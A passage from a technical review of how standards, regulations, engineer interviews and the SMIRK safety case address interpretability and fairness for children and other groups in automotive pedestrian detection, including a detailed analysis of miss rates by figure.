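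Each method received two points for meeting a criterion and one for partly meeting it. On the four criteria for hazard identification, the causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. Causal methods were judged necessary at stages where the gap was at least 30%, which also included data management and incident investigation. At the other four stages, causal methods had no advantage.

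This result depends heavily on the interpretation of "causal". In engineering, a causal account can simply be a well-reasoned one, while Priyadershi and colleagues require a model that predicts what would happen if someone changed the cause. They acknowledge that other interpretations would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves.

Their own experiment also shows that an explanation in the right form can still be incomplete. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, including fog, rain and excess brightness, and measured how much each disturbance changed a driving model's planned path. At their strict significance level, the causal model linked only three of the seven to a changed path. A plain comparison of disturbed and clean clips found an effect for all seven, so an assessor who accepted only causal diagrams would have missed four real effects.

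ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) addresses interpretability directly, but for AI systems in general.

### Data and fairness in ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins (2025) restates many of ISO/PAS 8800's "shall" requirements for data in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide from the British standards body BSI. Developers must define a life cycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance. They must identify the data properties that matter for safety and analyse how shortcomings in the data could violate a safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those shortcomings, and link each one to the safety requirement it supports.

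The relevant dataset properties include completeness, representativeness and independence. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the operational design domain includes night. Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leak caused by splitting successive video frames between the two. If one frame of a crossing child is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the detector has already trained on a nearly identical image, so its measured miss rate will be too low.

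Group fairness is much harder to find. The contents list has no heading on bias or fairness, and Hawkins's restatement includes no requirement to compare groups of people. The introduction cites ISO/IEC TR 24027, a general technical report on bias in AI, as one example of further guidance. ISO/IEC (2024) has also published TS 12791, a specification on treating unwanted bias, but it is not specific to vehicles.

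Some engineers treat fairness as a safety property. In their hands-off steering example, Abbaspour and colleagues use the method of ISO/PAS 8800 to derive a fairness requirement that accuracy vary by no more than 2% between conditions (urban, suburban and rural roads, and dry and wet surfaces). The limit therefore applies to differences between roads, not between groups of people. The researchers chose the 2% figure as an illustration.

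A developer could still use the data clauses to protect children. If the safety analysis identifies a shortage of children in the training images as a cause of dangerous misses, the developer has to address it. This only works if the analysis considers children separately.

### What a conforming requirement looks like

Hawkins's guide uses a stop-sign detector as its example, and the steps would be similar for pedestrians. Engineers first analyse the whole vehicle to set how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. They use this limit, together with the car's speed and braking distance, to derive a requirement that the detector correctly detect a sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. They also limit false detections and require the estimated position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

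Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single score, the mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare and damage. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one type of object. Finally, Hawkins sets requirements for the data. Among other things, the images must show signs found on UK roads, cover every viable combination of conditions, and include the same number of examples of each sign. The roughly 52,000 images came from Germany, so the developers had to remove irrelevant signs, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, and add artificial rain.

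The combined score shows how a requirement can weaken as engineers translate it. Consider a detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections and never finds the other 10%. Its average precision is

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

This detector passes the 0.90 test, but if the test frames all show signs within 80 metres, it falls short of the 95% required for safety. This case shows why developers need to follow Hawkins's instruction to justify that the chosen score satisfies the original requirements.

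The 95% requirement, if applied to pedestrians, would also allow a large gap in miss rates between adults and children. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, a detector that found 98% of adults and only 68% of children would pass, since 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. Requiring equal numbers of children and adults in the training data might narrow the gap but would not set a limit on it.

### European Union

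The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about groups of people than the ISO documents. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components of many regulated products. Article 10 requires the data for these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could affect people's health and safety or lead to discrimination.

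Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions for use must, where appropriate, describe how well the system performs for specific groups. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, but neither article sets a numerical threshold.

Testing a detector for a performance gap between skin tones requires labels that may reveal people's racial or ethnic origin, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 10(5) of the Act lets providers of high-risk systems process it when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. Providers must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Age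 is not in this specially protected category, so comparing children and adults does not need the exception, although ordinary privacy rules still apply.

Article 2(2) excludes AI in cars from nearly all of the Act because cars fall under the EU's type-approval laws, which require an authority to approve each new model before it goes on sale. However, Articles 107 and 109 require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components under those laws. The duty to use representative data will bind the maker of a pedestrian detector only once such a rule includes it.

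The date when the Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply therefore matters less for cars than for products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted set the start date for AI in regulated products at 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

### United States

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration took the opposite approach in 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. The standard requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking and specifies track tests in which the car must not touch a pedestrian mannequin. It has no rules about training data or explanations.

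The adult mannequin crosses the road, stands in the lane or walks ahead of the car, and the tests take place both in daylight and in the dark. The child mannequin runs out from behind parked vehicles while the car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. The child mannequin appears only in daylight. No test varies skin tone or clothing.

These are firm limits, but meeting them is only weak evidence about a detector's miss rate. By the same reasoning as for failure-free driving hours, a car that avoids the child mannequin in all five trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 45% in that scenario (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The test rules out a car that usually hits the child, but it cannot distinguish a car that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in a thousand.

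The rule as issued gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main US association, challenged it in court in January 2025.

### United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles that drive themselves, but not emergency braking in ordinary cars. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The Act sets no numerical safety requirement for any group of road users, so roads could become safer overall while becoming more dangerous for a small group such as wheelchair users.

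Official advice has gone further than the Act. In a consultation on automated vehicles, the Law Commission reported that the National Physical Laboratory had recommended letting investigators interrogate a car's decision-making system after an incident. The laboratory also wanted decisions to be explainable, and cars to store key data from before, during and after an accident. Omeiza and Kunze, in *2.8 Explainability*, guidance from the University of York's safety programme, object that the consultation paper did not explain further what this would require. They make the same complaint about general rules such as the EU's "right to explanation", which do not specify what a car maker owes to a passenger, an insurer or an investigator. In 2022, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published advice on self-driving vehicles that covered fairness and explainability, but the advice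 has no legal force.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers explainability in more detail. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from those for people who use the system in operation. A company applying for approval should identify which outputs need an explanation, for whom, and when. Each explanation should be clear, relevant and timely.

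The concept paper is guidance, and its objectives are qualitative, but they are closer to testable requirements than a general call for explainability because the applicant must state who each explanation is for and what purpose it serves. The objectives for people operating the system would transfer poorly to pedestrian braking, because a driver, unlike many pilots, has no time to consider an explanation. The objectives for engineers and investigators would transfer more easily.

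### Limits for particular groups

| Text | Legal force | Interpretability | Groups of people | Numerical limit for a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Nothing specific to trained models beyond advice | No specific provision | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Explainability in an informative annex | Indirectly, through complete and representative data | None in its contents list or in Hawkins's restatement |
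| EU AI Act | Binding, but reaches cars only through future type-approval rules | Users must be able to interpret the output | Representative data and checks for bias | None |
| FMVSS 127 | Binding once the compliance date arrives | None | Separate adult and child tests | No contact with a child mannequin at 10–50 km/h in daylight |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Binding for self-driving vehicles | None in the Act itself | Overall road safety | None |
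| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Detailed but qualitative objectives | No specific limit | None |

Of these texts, only FMVSS 127 sets a numerical limit for a particular group of road users. But that limit applies to the whole car in one scenario, and developers decide what limit, if any, to set on the gap in miss rates between children and adults.

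## Interviews with engineers about what they specify

Companies keep their targets confidential, so most evidence of what they specify comes from interviews with their engineers. These engineers talk mainly about safety and performance. Some mention unprompted that a model's behaviour is hard to explain, but engineers tend to discuss fairness only when an interviewer asks about it, and then they usually describe it as part of safety.

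### The interviews

Most of this research comes from Sweden. Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with ten people, two of them academics, about safety-critical systems in cars, telecommunications and other fields. *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems* (Jakobsson and Rohacova, 2024) is a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology based on interviews with ten people from a car maker, two companies in its supply chain and a research institute. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers about requirements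 that go out of date. The two annotation papers introduced earlier, *RE for AI in Practice* and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, each report 19 interviews with 20 people.

| Study | Interviews held | Interpretability | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habibullah and colleagues | December 2021 to April 2022 | Discussed, but not a first concern | Not mentioned by name |
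| Heyn and colleagues | Not stated | Four of ten describe a black box | Not among the 17 challenges |
| Jakobsson and Rohacova | Not stated | Raised by interviewees | Asked about directly, and mostly left implicit |
| *RE for AI in Practice* and *Data Annotation Quality Problems* | September 2024 to April 2025 | Not a main theme | Recommended for annotation guidelines |
| Saeeda and Abraham | March to June 2025 | Transparency is one of eleven changing quality requirements | Not among the eleven |

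The samples are small and not independent of one another. Researchers from Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg took part in every study. Hans-Martin Heyn worked on the first two and supervised the thesis with Hina Saeeda, who led the other three. The two annotation papers list identical participants, down to their years of experience, so they apparently draw on the same interviews. Some engineers may also have taken part in several studies, since the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts in a small industry. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between five unrelated teams in different countries would be.

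### The qualities engineers name

The engineers who spoke to Habibullah and colleagues named safety, performance, reliability, robustness and user comfort as important qualities. Safety came up in six of the seven interviews, and 12 of the 19 participants discussed it. The researchers remark that the list is short compared with the range of qualities in academic work.

Most of the trade-offs these engineers described were between safety and usefulness. One said they accept lower speeds because every risk grows with speed. Another preferred to narrow the operational design domain, which limits automated driving to certain situations. A third pointed out that a developer can always add sensors and computers for redundancy, but each addition costs the customer money and drains the battery faster, and with enough of them the car can drive for only a few minutes.

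None of the reported trade-offs involved giving up accuracy for interpretability or fairness. This is weak evidence that there is no such trade-off, because engineers who have never tried to build in either quality would not know whether doing so reduces accuracy.

Engineers struggle to choose a number even for accuracy. One asked whether finding 99% of the annotated boxes was enough, and how to weigh precision against recall. Jakobsson and Rohacova heard the same doubt about whether a model needs 90% or 95%, and two of their interviewees linked it to how much risk society accepts. Their interviewees also noted that a stricter target takes more data to verify. By the 3/n rule, a claim of more than 90% accuracy needs about 30 independent test cases without an error, while a claim of 99.999% needs about 300,000. To make the second claim separately for children, a developer would need about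 300,000 such cases with children in them.

### Explanations come after a working system

In the interviews by Habibullah and colleagues, explainability came up in connection with testing but not among the qualities the engineers listed. These engineers treat interpretability mainly as a tool for finding faults. They described building something that might work, checking the results and adjusting it, and they try to understand the model's inner workings only once it reaches a limit they cannot explain. One said that their team was still trying to get the whole system working and would look into why it works later.

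Jakobsson and Rohacova's interview guide had questions about fairness but none about explainability, yet interviewees raised explainability anyway. They said it is hard to argue that a system is safe when nobody can explain why it failed to identify an object. One researcher called a model that cannot be explained "kind of useless" for many safety-critical applications. In practice, the companies set statistical thresholds instead, which is closer to requiring reliability than interpretability.

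Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people, four of whom said they could see only a model's inputs and outputs. Without access to a network's inner states, the interviewees could not build a failure model, which engineers use to decide what a runtime monitor should detect. In conventional software, engineers build a failure model by dividing a program into components and tracing how a fault in one could spread and cause a failure.

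Some of this opacity comes from secrecy rather than from the mathematics of neural networks, according to Heyn and colleagues. One interviewee, who worked on automated driving, could not tell whether an error in the car's behaviour arose in classification, planning or execution, and later explained that the supplier did not want to reveal the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property.

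The recommendation is sensible, although it rests largely on this one interview. If the supplier shared the detector's boxes and scores, the car maker could see whether the detector missed the child or the planner ignored a correct detection, but not why the child's score was low. Even a detector built on readable concepts would be a black box to the car maker if the supplier kept those concepts secret. A car maker that wants interpretability therefore has to ask for it in the supply contract as well as the technical specification.

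Because engineers cannot easily argue that the model is safe, companies often rely on a separate monitor. One interviewee objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. Another reported that the monitor lowers the true positive rate, because a correct detection must also pass a second check. For example, if a detector finds 90 of 100 people and the monitor wrongly rejects three of them, the miss rate rises from 10% to 13%. This interviewee still thought the monitor was good for safety. This is one engineer's unmeasured observation, but it is the clearest example of a loss of accuracy in these interviews. The loss comes from using a monitor as a substitute for understanding the model, not from making the model interpretable.

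A monitor that rejects inputs unlike the training data might also reject correct detections of children more often than those of other people if the training data contained few children. None of the interviewees raised this possibility.

In Saeeda and Abraham's interviews, transparency is one of eleven quality requirements, including cybersecurity and scalability, that change as systems develop. The associate professor they quote on transparency wanted predictions that end users can understand. The engineers in the earlier studies instead wanted transparency for themselves and for whoever assesses the system's safety.

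Studies not limited to cars give interpretability and fairness more prominence. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists and concluded that requirements engineers need to be aware of new quality requirements such as explainability and freedom from discrimination. Jakobsson and Rohacova cite a 2023 study of practitioners by Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff for the view that machine learning increases the need for quality requirements, especially fairness, transparency, privacy, security and safety. Neither result shows that engineers in other sectors write such requirements more often. The difference may reflect the kind of system people have in mind, since discrimination is a more familiar concern in lending or hiring than in braking.

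### Fairness as a part of safety

Jakobsson and Rohacova provide the most direct evidence on fairness. After participants objected to the initial definition of fairness, the researchers added alternatives from another paper and let people choose.

The interviewees generally do not write fairness requirements. Many thought that such requirements would make sense for cars, but some argued that safety and performance requirements already cover fairness. They reasoned that a detector that is worse at finding one type of pedestrian is less safe, whatever the cause. One engineer's definition of a person includes a minimum and maximum size, because children and wheelchair users take up less of the image than standing adults, and the engineer classed this as a performance requirement. Another compared unfair detection to a car that stops whenever a road sign is tilted by a few degrees, since both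 problems come from unrepresentative data.

The engineers are right that missing more children makes a car less safe, other things being equal. But a size range only establishes that a child counts as a person. It does not limit how many children the detector may miss. An overall safety measure can also improve while detection of children gets worse. Suppose that engineers retrain the detector from the invented test used earlier, and at the 0.5 threshold it now misses 54 adults and 35 children:

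| | Adults missed (of 900) | Children missed (of 100) | Miss rate, everyone | Miss-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 25 | 11.5% | 15 points |
| After retraining | 54 | 35 | 8.9% | 29 points |

The new detector misses fewer people in total, so it would pass any requirement on the overall miss rate that the old one passed. Its release would depend on how the developer compares versions, and interviewees in the study by Saeeda and Abraham described two rules. A machine-learning engineer accepted that a new version may do worse somewhere if a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. Under that rule, the developer could release the retrained detector. A solution architect described calculating accuracy for all scenarios and then taking the lowest value.

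The architect's rule would reject the retrained detector if the developer treats children as a separate scenario. The rule would then work as a fairness requirement, although the architect did not present it as one. The interviews do not show which rule is more common.

Retraining also makes earlier fairness tests less informative. A fairness gap measured on last year's detector may be quite different in this year's. Saeeda and Abraham use the term "requirements debt" for requirements that become outdated, inconsistent or incomplete and cause extra work later. They argue that it builds up because models, sensors and regulations change faster than companies update their documents and repeat their tests. The interviews make this explanation plausible, but they cannot show how much requirements debt any company has.

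An engineer's silence about fairness is weak evidence that a company ignores it. One interviewee in the study by Habibullah and colleagues asked how to ensure that test scenarios cover a wide enough variety of children. This is a question about group fairness, although the account never uses the word "fairness" for what the engineers discussed. An engineer's assurance is equally weak evidence that a company addresses fairness, because an engineer may sincerely say that the safety requirements cover children when nobody has calculated the miss rate for children. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not report checking it against the companies' requirement documents.

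It is also unclear how widely engineers share the view that fairness is already included. Jakobsson and Rohacova sent their findings back to the interviewees in a survey. Only three people answered, and they disagreed on this point.

### From a vague data requirement to a box in an image

Several engineers believe that unrepresentative data causes unfair detection. If so, data requirements should address the problem, but Heyn and colleagues found these requirements to be vague. Six of their ten interviewees said they had no clear requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One had instructions to collect data in varying weather and did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Companies often choose data by habits that have developed over time and that nobody has properly documented. Engineers who cannot say what share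 of the images should be dark are unlikely to know what share should contain children.

Some engineers correct the data after testing. One told Habibullah and colleagues that if a model performs poorly at night or in snow, engineers can select more samples from those conditions. The same method would work for children if testers measured the model's performance on them separately.

The next difficulty is getting the requirement to the annotators. An interviewee in the study by Jakobsson and Rohacova said they could not trace their client's annotation instructions back to what the car maker wanted. The same person doubted that tracing would help much, and two of the three survey respondents did not see a problem. But an interviewee in *Data Annotation Quality Problems* described instructions that are incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators, and another said annotators would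 do better work if they knew what the data were for.

The instructions can be long and unclear. One expert objected to 140-page guidelines, and others were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian or whether a person on a scooter is relevant. *RE for AI in Practice* reports that problems with rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews.

Small ambiguities in annotation instructions can change a measured miss rate. One interviewee pointed out that annotators differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark "only visible parts". If a parked car hides the lower half of a child, an annotator might draw a box around the visible half, while the detector returns a box of the same width around the whole body. The overlap is then exactly 50% of the boxes' combined area. Under a rule that requires more than 50%, the test records a missed child and a false positive,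 even though the detector found the child. If the annotator had drawn a box around the whole body, the test would have counted the same output as correct. A parked car hides more of a child than of an adult, so inconsistent boxes could distort the measured difference in miss rates between children and adults.

Tight budgets make annotation errors more likely. Interviewees in *RE for AI in Practice* reported that a team had cut its manual checks from 10% of annotations to 5%, and that annotators skip difficult cases to meet quotas. One said annotation tools have no presets for rare scenarios such as partly hidden pedestrians at night. Another estimated that correcting errors caused by budget cuts costs three times as much as labelling correctly the first time. These figures are individual recollections rather than industry averages.

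*Data Annotation Quality Problems* sorts the errors into 18 types, two of which directly concern fairness. Selection bias means the data over-represent common conditions, such as sunny weather. Attribute omission means annotators leave out details such as whether a person is partly hidden, or attributes needed to check diversity. Without a record of age, testers would have to label the images again to compare children with adults. In the study by Jakobsson and Rohacova, the engineer who described the size range also said that their company labels everyone as a person, without distinguishing men from women.

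The list of 18 error types reflects how often people mentioned each error, not how dangerous it is. The researchers started with 64 candidates and removed those with three or fewer mentions. Four industry experts then reviewed the list and found it useful. One suggestion was to add a matrix of severity and probability. Neither annotation paper measured how much any type of error changes a detector's miss rate.

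One quality expert in *RE for AI in Practice* disagreed with leaving fairness implicit and said it should be a system requirement, like safety. The paper recommends building fairness into annotation guidelines from the start. When money is short, a separate fairness requirement would give a developer a reason to pay annotators to record age. With only a general safety requirement, the developer would have to notice that those labels are missing.

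## A published safety case for pedestrian braking

Car makers keep their requirements confidential, but a Swedish research project has published a full set for SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system from the earlier examples. Borg and colleagues also report the design decisions and test results. Even so, the industrial partners were so wary of liability that the team removed most traces of who had contributed what.

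In the *SMIRK* code repository, the research institute RISE forbids using the system in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces, and the team assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262.

### What the ratings changed

Borg and colleagues gave each of ten qualities a low, medium or high priority. They rated fairness, reliability and functional suitability high, and interpretability medium. They call interpretability vital for any cyber-physical system and add that machine learning "exacerbates the need further", but do not explain why they rated it only medium. They write that fairness mainly affects the requirements on data.

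The interpretability rating did not change the detector. SMIRK uses YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf network that the team chose for its balance of speed and accuracy and did not modify. YOLOv5s does not explain its outputs, and the system's requirements do not include explanations.

The rating did change how the team chose between versions of the network. Training produces many versions, and the software keeps the one with the best score. By default, YOLOv5 calculates that score as

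score = 0.1 × AP(50%) + 0.9 × mean AP(50% to 95%)

where AP is average precision and the percentages state how much a detected box must overlap the annotated one. Borg and colleagues dropped the second term because a simpler score is easier for an assessor to understand. They note that they could instead have made the score more complex, for example by rewarding versions that detect both genders and all sizes of people well. So when interpretability and fairness competed, the medium-rated quality won.

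The safety case follows AMLAS, a procedure for building safety cases for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure, which gives developers a lot of freedom over interpretability. The guidance classes interpretability as a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a system. Under the guidance, developers should make it a safety requirement only if they can link it clearly to a safety outcome.

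An earlier paper from the project, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), describes larger plans. It applies a European ethics checklist to SMIRK as if an imaginary supplier, "Company X", were developing it. In that plan, interpretability mostly means keeping records. The car would log every decision with its camera image and radar data, so that engineers could later reproduce the output and find out which training images influenced it. The log would also have to distinguish a person the network missed from one whom a later safety check rejected, a distinction that matters a great deal in SMIRK's results.

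### From a braking rule to data requirements

AMLAS has six stages, from defining the scope to installing the trained model in the vehicle. Each ends with a written argument, and together they require 34 pieces of evidence. The main idea is to translate a requirement on the vehicle, step by step, into requirements that developers can test on a model or a data set.

SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements. For the "if" part, the system must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. For the "only if" part, it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. The team then added numerical limits, including a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres.

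The safety case also requires the system to identify upright pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their pose, size or appearance. The size and appearance requirements are the closest the system comes to a fairness requirement on the detector itself, but neither sets a numerical target. Both were added late, after reviewers noticed during a formal inspection of the document that they were missing.

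Under AMLAS, developers should consider four properties of their data that Ashmore and colleagues had proposed. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) had already turned these properties into requirements for a car that detects pedestrians at crossings, in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*. Borg and colleagues adapted those requirements.

| Property | What it asks of the data | Example from SMIRK |
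|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Images match the intended use | Every image shows a road from a vehicle's viewpoint |
| Complete | Images cover the full range of conditions | Pedestrians appear at 10 to 100 metres, from standing still to running at 15 km/h |
| Balanced | No important group or feature is too rare | Enough samples to ensure "AI fairness" by gender and by age |
| Accurate | Labels are correct | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large in any dimension |

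Balance is separate from completeness because a data set can include every group and still contain too little data on one of them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. The data included women, so it might have met a loose completeness requirement. A balance requirement on gender would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the model's accuracy for women.

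SMIRK's two balance requirements, on gender and age, are much vaguer than the requirements near them in the table. An engineer can check whether a box is more than 10% too large, but "ensures AI fairness" could mean equal numbers, shares that match the population, or equal miss rates. Borg and colleagues refer readers to the European Commission's ethics guidelines for a definition. That is not much help, because the 2021 paper had criticised the checklist based on those guidelines for asking developers to define fairness without suggesting any definitions.

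Borg and colleagues provide a table that links each data requirement to the system requirements it supports. The two balance requirements support the general duties to identify pedestrians and reject unfamiliar input, but they don't directly support any of the performance or robustness requirements. The 7% limit on misses depends on only one data requirement, that the images include all types of pedestrian found in the operational design domain.

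In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) argue that software often discriminates because developers neither specify fairness well nor verify it, and that research has been too quick to blame algorithms and data. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens. SMIRK fits the description fairly well. Its developers cared about fairness more than most, rating it high and writing requirements for it, but they never specified what result would count as unfair.

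### Who is in the images

The simulator had eight suitable human figures: four men, three women and one boy. One of the men was a construction worker, and the other six adults wore casual, business casual or business clothes. The simulator's catalogue had no girls or female road workers, and no way to vary ethnicity. Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road from either side at various speeds and angles or moving along it.

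Borg and colleagues compared the resulting shares with Swedish statistics. They also divided the images into three separate sets, and the last three columns below show the shares for each set, calculated from the number of figures in it.

| | Population | Pedestrian accidents | Pedestrian deaths | All SMIRK data | Development set | Internal test set | Verification set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
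| Children and young adults (0–19) | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Men (20+) | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Women (20+) | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

The team aimed for shares close to those in fatal accidents, then raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias. Children make up 12.5% of the images, but would have made up 27% if the team had matched all accidents instead. The team used eight figures, one of them a child, in equal numbers of scenarios, so it could change a group's share only in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

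More seriously, the shares for the whole data set do not show that the development set, the only part a network learns from, contained two men, one woman and no children. The requirement to balance the data by age therefore had no effect on what the detector learned about children.

The team put each figure in only one set to keep near-identical images out of the tests. The single child could therefore be used to train the detector or to test it, but not both. They saved the child for the verification set, which independent engineers used for the final test. This made the test harder and more trustworthy, but it left children out of the training.

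The plans for Company X, the imaginary supplier, were much broader. It would sample people to match the EU population, use a safety standard's checklist of user groups, and consult organisations representing elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children. It would also test the model with IBM's bias-detection software. A simulator with eight figures could not support most of this, but the team could still have set a limit on the miss rate for each figure.

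### The runtime check

The detector learned from only a few kinds of object, so it sometimes takes a cone or a pyramid for a pedestrian. To stop the car braking for such objects, SMIRK has an out-of-distribution detector, a runtime check that rejects images unlike the training data. At its centre is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers, here 1,024, and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It learns to do this with the training images, so it tends to rebuild familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly. The check measures the difference between each original value xᵢ and the rebuilt value x′ᵢ:

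reconstruction error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If the autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control. This check works well only if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar people better than pyramids, which its training does not guarantee.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the landscape obscured the small differences between a person and a cone. They then gave it only the area around the detector's box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. They also turned the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders.

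A rejection is final under a rule that Borg and colleagues call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the check wrongly rejects a person in one image before the car has started to brake, the system cannot use later images of the same person to correct the mistake.

### What the check gained and cost

These are the results on the verification set, with the miss rates and other figures as Borg and colleagues calculate them.

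| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Miss rate, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the check, the detector produced about two false positives per thousand images, twice the permitted number. With the check, SMIRK rejected every geometric shape. Within 80 metres, false positives fell from 330 to 23, but misses rose from 210 to 2,972, so the check added about nine misses for every false positive it removed. This ratio would be different on a real road, because the team chose how many cubes and pyramids to put in the test.

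All 2,762 additional misses were of people less than 50 metres from the car. At 70 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in less than three seconds, so misses within this range matter most.

The last row of the table has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. In the requirements, Borg and colleagues allow two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences. In the results, they apply a 3% limit and conclude that SMIRK passes. The detector alone meets both limits, but SMIRK with the check meets only the 3% limit.

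The misses also clustered strongly within sequences. If the 2,972 misses had fallen at random among the images of people within 80 metres, only about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was six times as high.

### Whom the check rejects

Borg and colleagues also report separate results for men, women and children, across all distances. The verification set represents each group with a single human figure, so "men" means the construction worker and "women" means one woman in business clothes.

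| Figure | Images containing the figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the runtime check | Added by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. Before the check, the detector missed the worker less often than either of the other two figures. Afterwards, the worker's miss rate was about 30 times the woman's.

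The check probably increased misses for the worker because of something about his appearance, not because he is a man. For a different man in the internal test set, who wore business casual clothes, the check raised the number of misses only from 99 to 109.

Clothing is the most likely explanation. The autoencoder trained on people in casual, business casual and business clothes, so the worker's outfit was new to it. The child was also new, but the child's jeans and sweatshirt may have resembled what the casually dressed man wore in the training images. Stretching each box to a standard shape also removes much of the size difference between a child and an adult but leaves the clothing visible. Borg and colleagues do not discuss the worker's results, and testing this explanation properly would require showing the same figure in different clothes.

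In the internal test, with its two ordinary adults, the check raised the miss rate within 50 metres only from 0.28% to 0.31%. A team that ran only this test would have thought the check caused almost no extra misses. On the verification set, the increase was about 90 times as large. The average increase in misses from a runtime check therefore means little without a description of the people in the test.

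### The construction worker within 50 metres

The 7% limit applies within 50 metres, but Borg and colleagues do not give a separate miss rate for the worker at that distance. The following estimate, which is not their finding, combines counts from several of their tables and rests on one assumption.

1. With the runtime check, SMIRK missed people in 2,927 images within 50 metres. One table gives 2,972, which is the count for 80 metres, but the number of successful detections in the same row implies 2,927.
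2. Of these misses, 249 were of the child, which leaves 2,927 − 249 = 2,678 misses of adults.
3. SMIRK missed the woman 87 times at all distances, so it missed her at most 87 times within 50 metres. That leaves at least 2,678 − 87 = 2,591 misses of the worker. The worker's total at all distances was 2,600, so the number lies between 2,591 and 2,600.
4. Within 50 metres, 87,012 images contained a person (84,085 detected and 2,927 missed). The child was in 28,964 of them, which leaves 58,048 images of adults.
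5. The assumption is that half of these adult images show the worker and half show the woman, or 29,024 each.
6. The worker's miss rate is then between 2,591 / 29,024 = 8.9% and 2,600 / 29,024 = 9.0%.

Borg and colleagues divide by all images in the relevant range, including some with nobody in view. The worker's rate is about 8.4% by that method, assuming those images also divide equally between the adults. The rate is above 7% by either method.

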